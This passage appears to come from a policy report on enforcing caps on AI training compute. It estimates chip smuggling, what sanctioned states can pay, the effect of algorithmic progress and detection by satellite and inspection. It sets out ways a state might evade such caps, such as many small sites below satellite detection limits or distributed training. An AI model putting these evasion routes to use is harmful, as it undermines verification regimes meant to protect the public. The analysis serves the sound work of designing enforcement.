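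The 50% mark-up is at the low end of what Epoch AI reports for China, where smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The 30% seizure rate is probably too high. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators detect about 25% of diverted compute, a figure it based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Investigators often detect a shipment only after it has arrived, for example when they catch a repeat offender and check old orders.

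### What sanctioned states could pay

Sanctioned governments have raised enough money to pay for the smaller run many times over. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia 2025) reports that North Korea stole about $2 billion that year, which is thirty times the $66 million cost of the smaller run but only about a tenth of the $19 billion cost of the larger run. Iraq's oil smuggling brought in about $900 million a year, and Iran's possible technology buyers handled $413 million in 2024.

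North Korea had stolen about $6.75 billion in cryptocurrency by December 2025, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2 billion in 2025* (2025). The Binance theft then added $6.3 billion. Together, these sums would buy 290,000 chips at the normal price, but North Korea can't convert all of the money into cash and has other uses for it. In *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity*, Owen and També (2026) assume that the proceeds of its thefts in 2024 and 2025 directly support its weapons programme.

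Russia could probably raise $19 billion, about 1.5 times what it spent on battlefield goods in 2023, but it would have more trouble getting the chips. To end up with 290,000 after seizures, it would have to order about 414,000, more than 60% of the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in two years.

### How long the state can wait

The $9 billion figure depends heavily on the deadline. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could complete 10²⁷ FLOP in two years using faster 8-bit arithmetic. Those chips would cost about $610 million, which North Korea could afford. On the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only 20 chips.

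A developer in a race has a reason not to wait two years, because a competitor that starts later with better chips and algorithms may finish first. Parshall uses a simple formula for the longest run worth starting:

*T* = 1 ÷ (*g*ₕ + *g*ₛ + *g*ᵢ)

Here *g*ₕ, *g*ₛ and *g*ᵢ are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At today's rates, *T* is about four and a half months. If a treaty slowed all three, *T* would be about two years. A successful global cap would therefore make it more worthwhile for a state to train slowly, which takes fewer chips.

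For a fixed cap, a better measure of tolerable leakage may be the number of hidden chips needed to exceed it within a year. At 16-bit speed, exceeding a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 80 H100s, or ten servers, and exceeding a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 80,000. This helps explain why the MIRI draft also limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents, which would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

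The 40% efficiency figure matters less. A state with mismatched second-hand equipment might achieve 20% and so need twice as many chips. Twenty servers are not much harder to smuggle than ten, but finding 160,000 chips rather than 80,000 could delay a larger project considerably.

### Keeping a rival behind

An export control meant to preserve a lead can work despite far more leakage. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If Washington wanted to keep China's total below a fifth of the US total, China's share could rise to about 14% of the world's compute before the policy failed. That increase of four percentage points is larger than the share of the world's compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which was about 3%.

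The effect of smuggling can also be expressed as time. Smuggled chips were about a third of China's compute, so without them China would have had two-thirds as much. While the leaders' training compute grows fivefold a year, that reduction would put China about three months further behind:

ln(1.5) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 0.25 years

Losing three months could matter in a close race, but it wouldn't end the American lead. The calculation assumes that both countries use the same share of their chips for their largest training run. If the Chinese government put the country's chips into one project, China could come closer to the frontier than calculated.

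A fixed stock of smuggled chips also matters less as the largest data centres grow. Today 290,000 H100s have about a fifth of the computing power of Colossus 2. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, in a year the same chips will have about 6% of the largest site's computing power.

Even large-scale smuggling of components might not close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output of computing power would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

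### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year as algorithms and data improve. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years to hold models at the same ability. Four H100s could exceed the lower cap in a month, and payment controls will not stop a government from buying that many chips.

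Newer estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds about threefold a year, but it measures the cost of running models rather than training them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by weighting some levels of ability more than others. Direct comparisons of models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) range from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. These comparisons rest on few data, and the paper calls the method unreliable.

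One reason for the disagreement is that the gains may depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 6 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds for larger runs, a developer limited to small runs benefits less from new methods, and a low cap stays effective for longer than progress at the frontier suggests. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the proposed cap.

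The table shows how long it would take, at each rate, for a run that needs 290,000 chips today to need only 1,000. The lowest rate is Epoch AI's reading of the Transformer study for runs of 10²³ FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Years until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 7 |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 5 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2.5 |
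| 60-fold | MIRI | 1.4 |

A high cap therefore becomes as hard to enforce as a low one within about one to seven years, unless progress in algorithms slows. The MIRI draft would restrict research into better algorithms for this reason. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps, citing an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute requirement about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

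Better algorithms don't necessarily shrink a lead, because the leader can use them too. But if the concern is a particular dangerous ability, a lead only delays rivals in acquiring it. A rival with a seventh of the leader's compute could match the leader's present models without obtaining another chip, in about 21 months if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or ten months if it grows tenfold.

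### Chips already in the country

A payment cut-off can't remove chips that arrived before it began. ChinaTalk estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly ten times the number needed to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. At 40% efficiency, it could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under nine hours. Stopping imports could slow the growth of China's computing power but not keep China below either cap.

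States with few chips could stockpile them while a treaty is under negotiation. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments may do this to keep some unmonitored computing power, and that smuggled chips may leave no financial or supply records for investigators to follow.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20 million AI chips remain unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of missing chips, even if their share of the total seems tolerable. A million chips could carry out three runs of 10²⁷ FLOP at once, or about a thousand runs of 10²⁴. Most of them are probably in ordinary businesses, and a sanctioned state would have to gather them first.

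### Power, cooling and scattered sites

Large clusters are much easier to find. Parshall estimates that an H100 needs about 1.6 kilowatts with cooling, so 1,000 need 1.6 megawatts and 290,000 about 460 megawatts. The larger site would also cost far more than its chips alone. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion. At the same cost per unit of computing power, a site equal to 290,000 H100s would cost about $23 billion.

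Other governments have time to notice a large data centre while it is being built. The largest take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub*, and their cooling equipment is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. In one test, a computer program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s is harder to identify because it has the kind of cooling units also found on hospitals and hotels.

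Newer chips help a state stay below that size. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data centre with 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of computing equipment, which Epoch AI expects to grow to 904,000 and 395 megawatts by 2028. At the 2028 efficiency, equipment equal to 10,000 H100s would need less than 5 megawatts. Smugglers also have fewer servers to move, since one with eight B200s has as much computing power as 18 H100s. Computing power per dollar improves more slowly, by a factor of about 1.3 a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

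A state could also divide 290,000 chips among about 30 sites, each near the limit of what satellites can detect. Each site would train its own copy of the model and periodically share updates with the others, so the sites wouldn't need connections as fast as those inside a normal data centre. Parshall finds that this requires little extra compute unless the sites are numerous and have little memory or slow connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* describes the method as technically feasible at frontier scale, but says decentralised developers are unlikely to gather that much compute this decade. A government that can order its data centres to cooperate would have less trouble gathering it.

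Random inspections can find even small sites if a run is spread over enough of them. Parshall considers a run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over about 130 sites in the United States, each with 16 chips hidden behind the electricity meter of a larger business. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 13 sites, so the same chance would require about 24,000 inspections a year. These figures assume that inspectors can trust the electricity data and enter any building, but a sanctioned government controls its own power grid and can refuse them entry.
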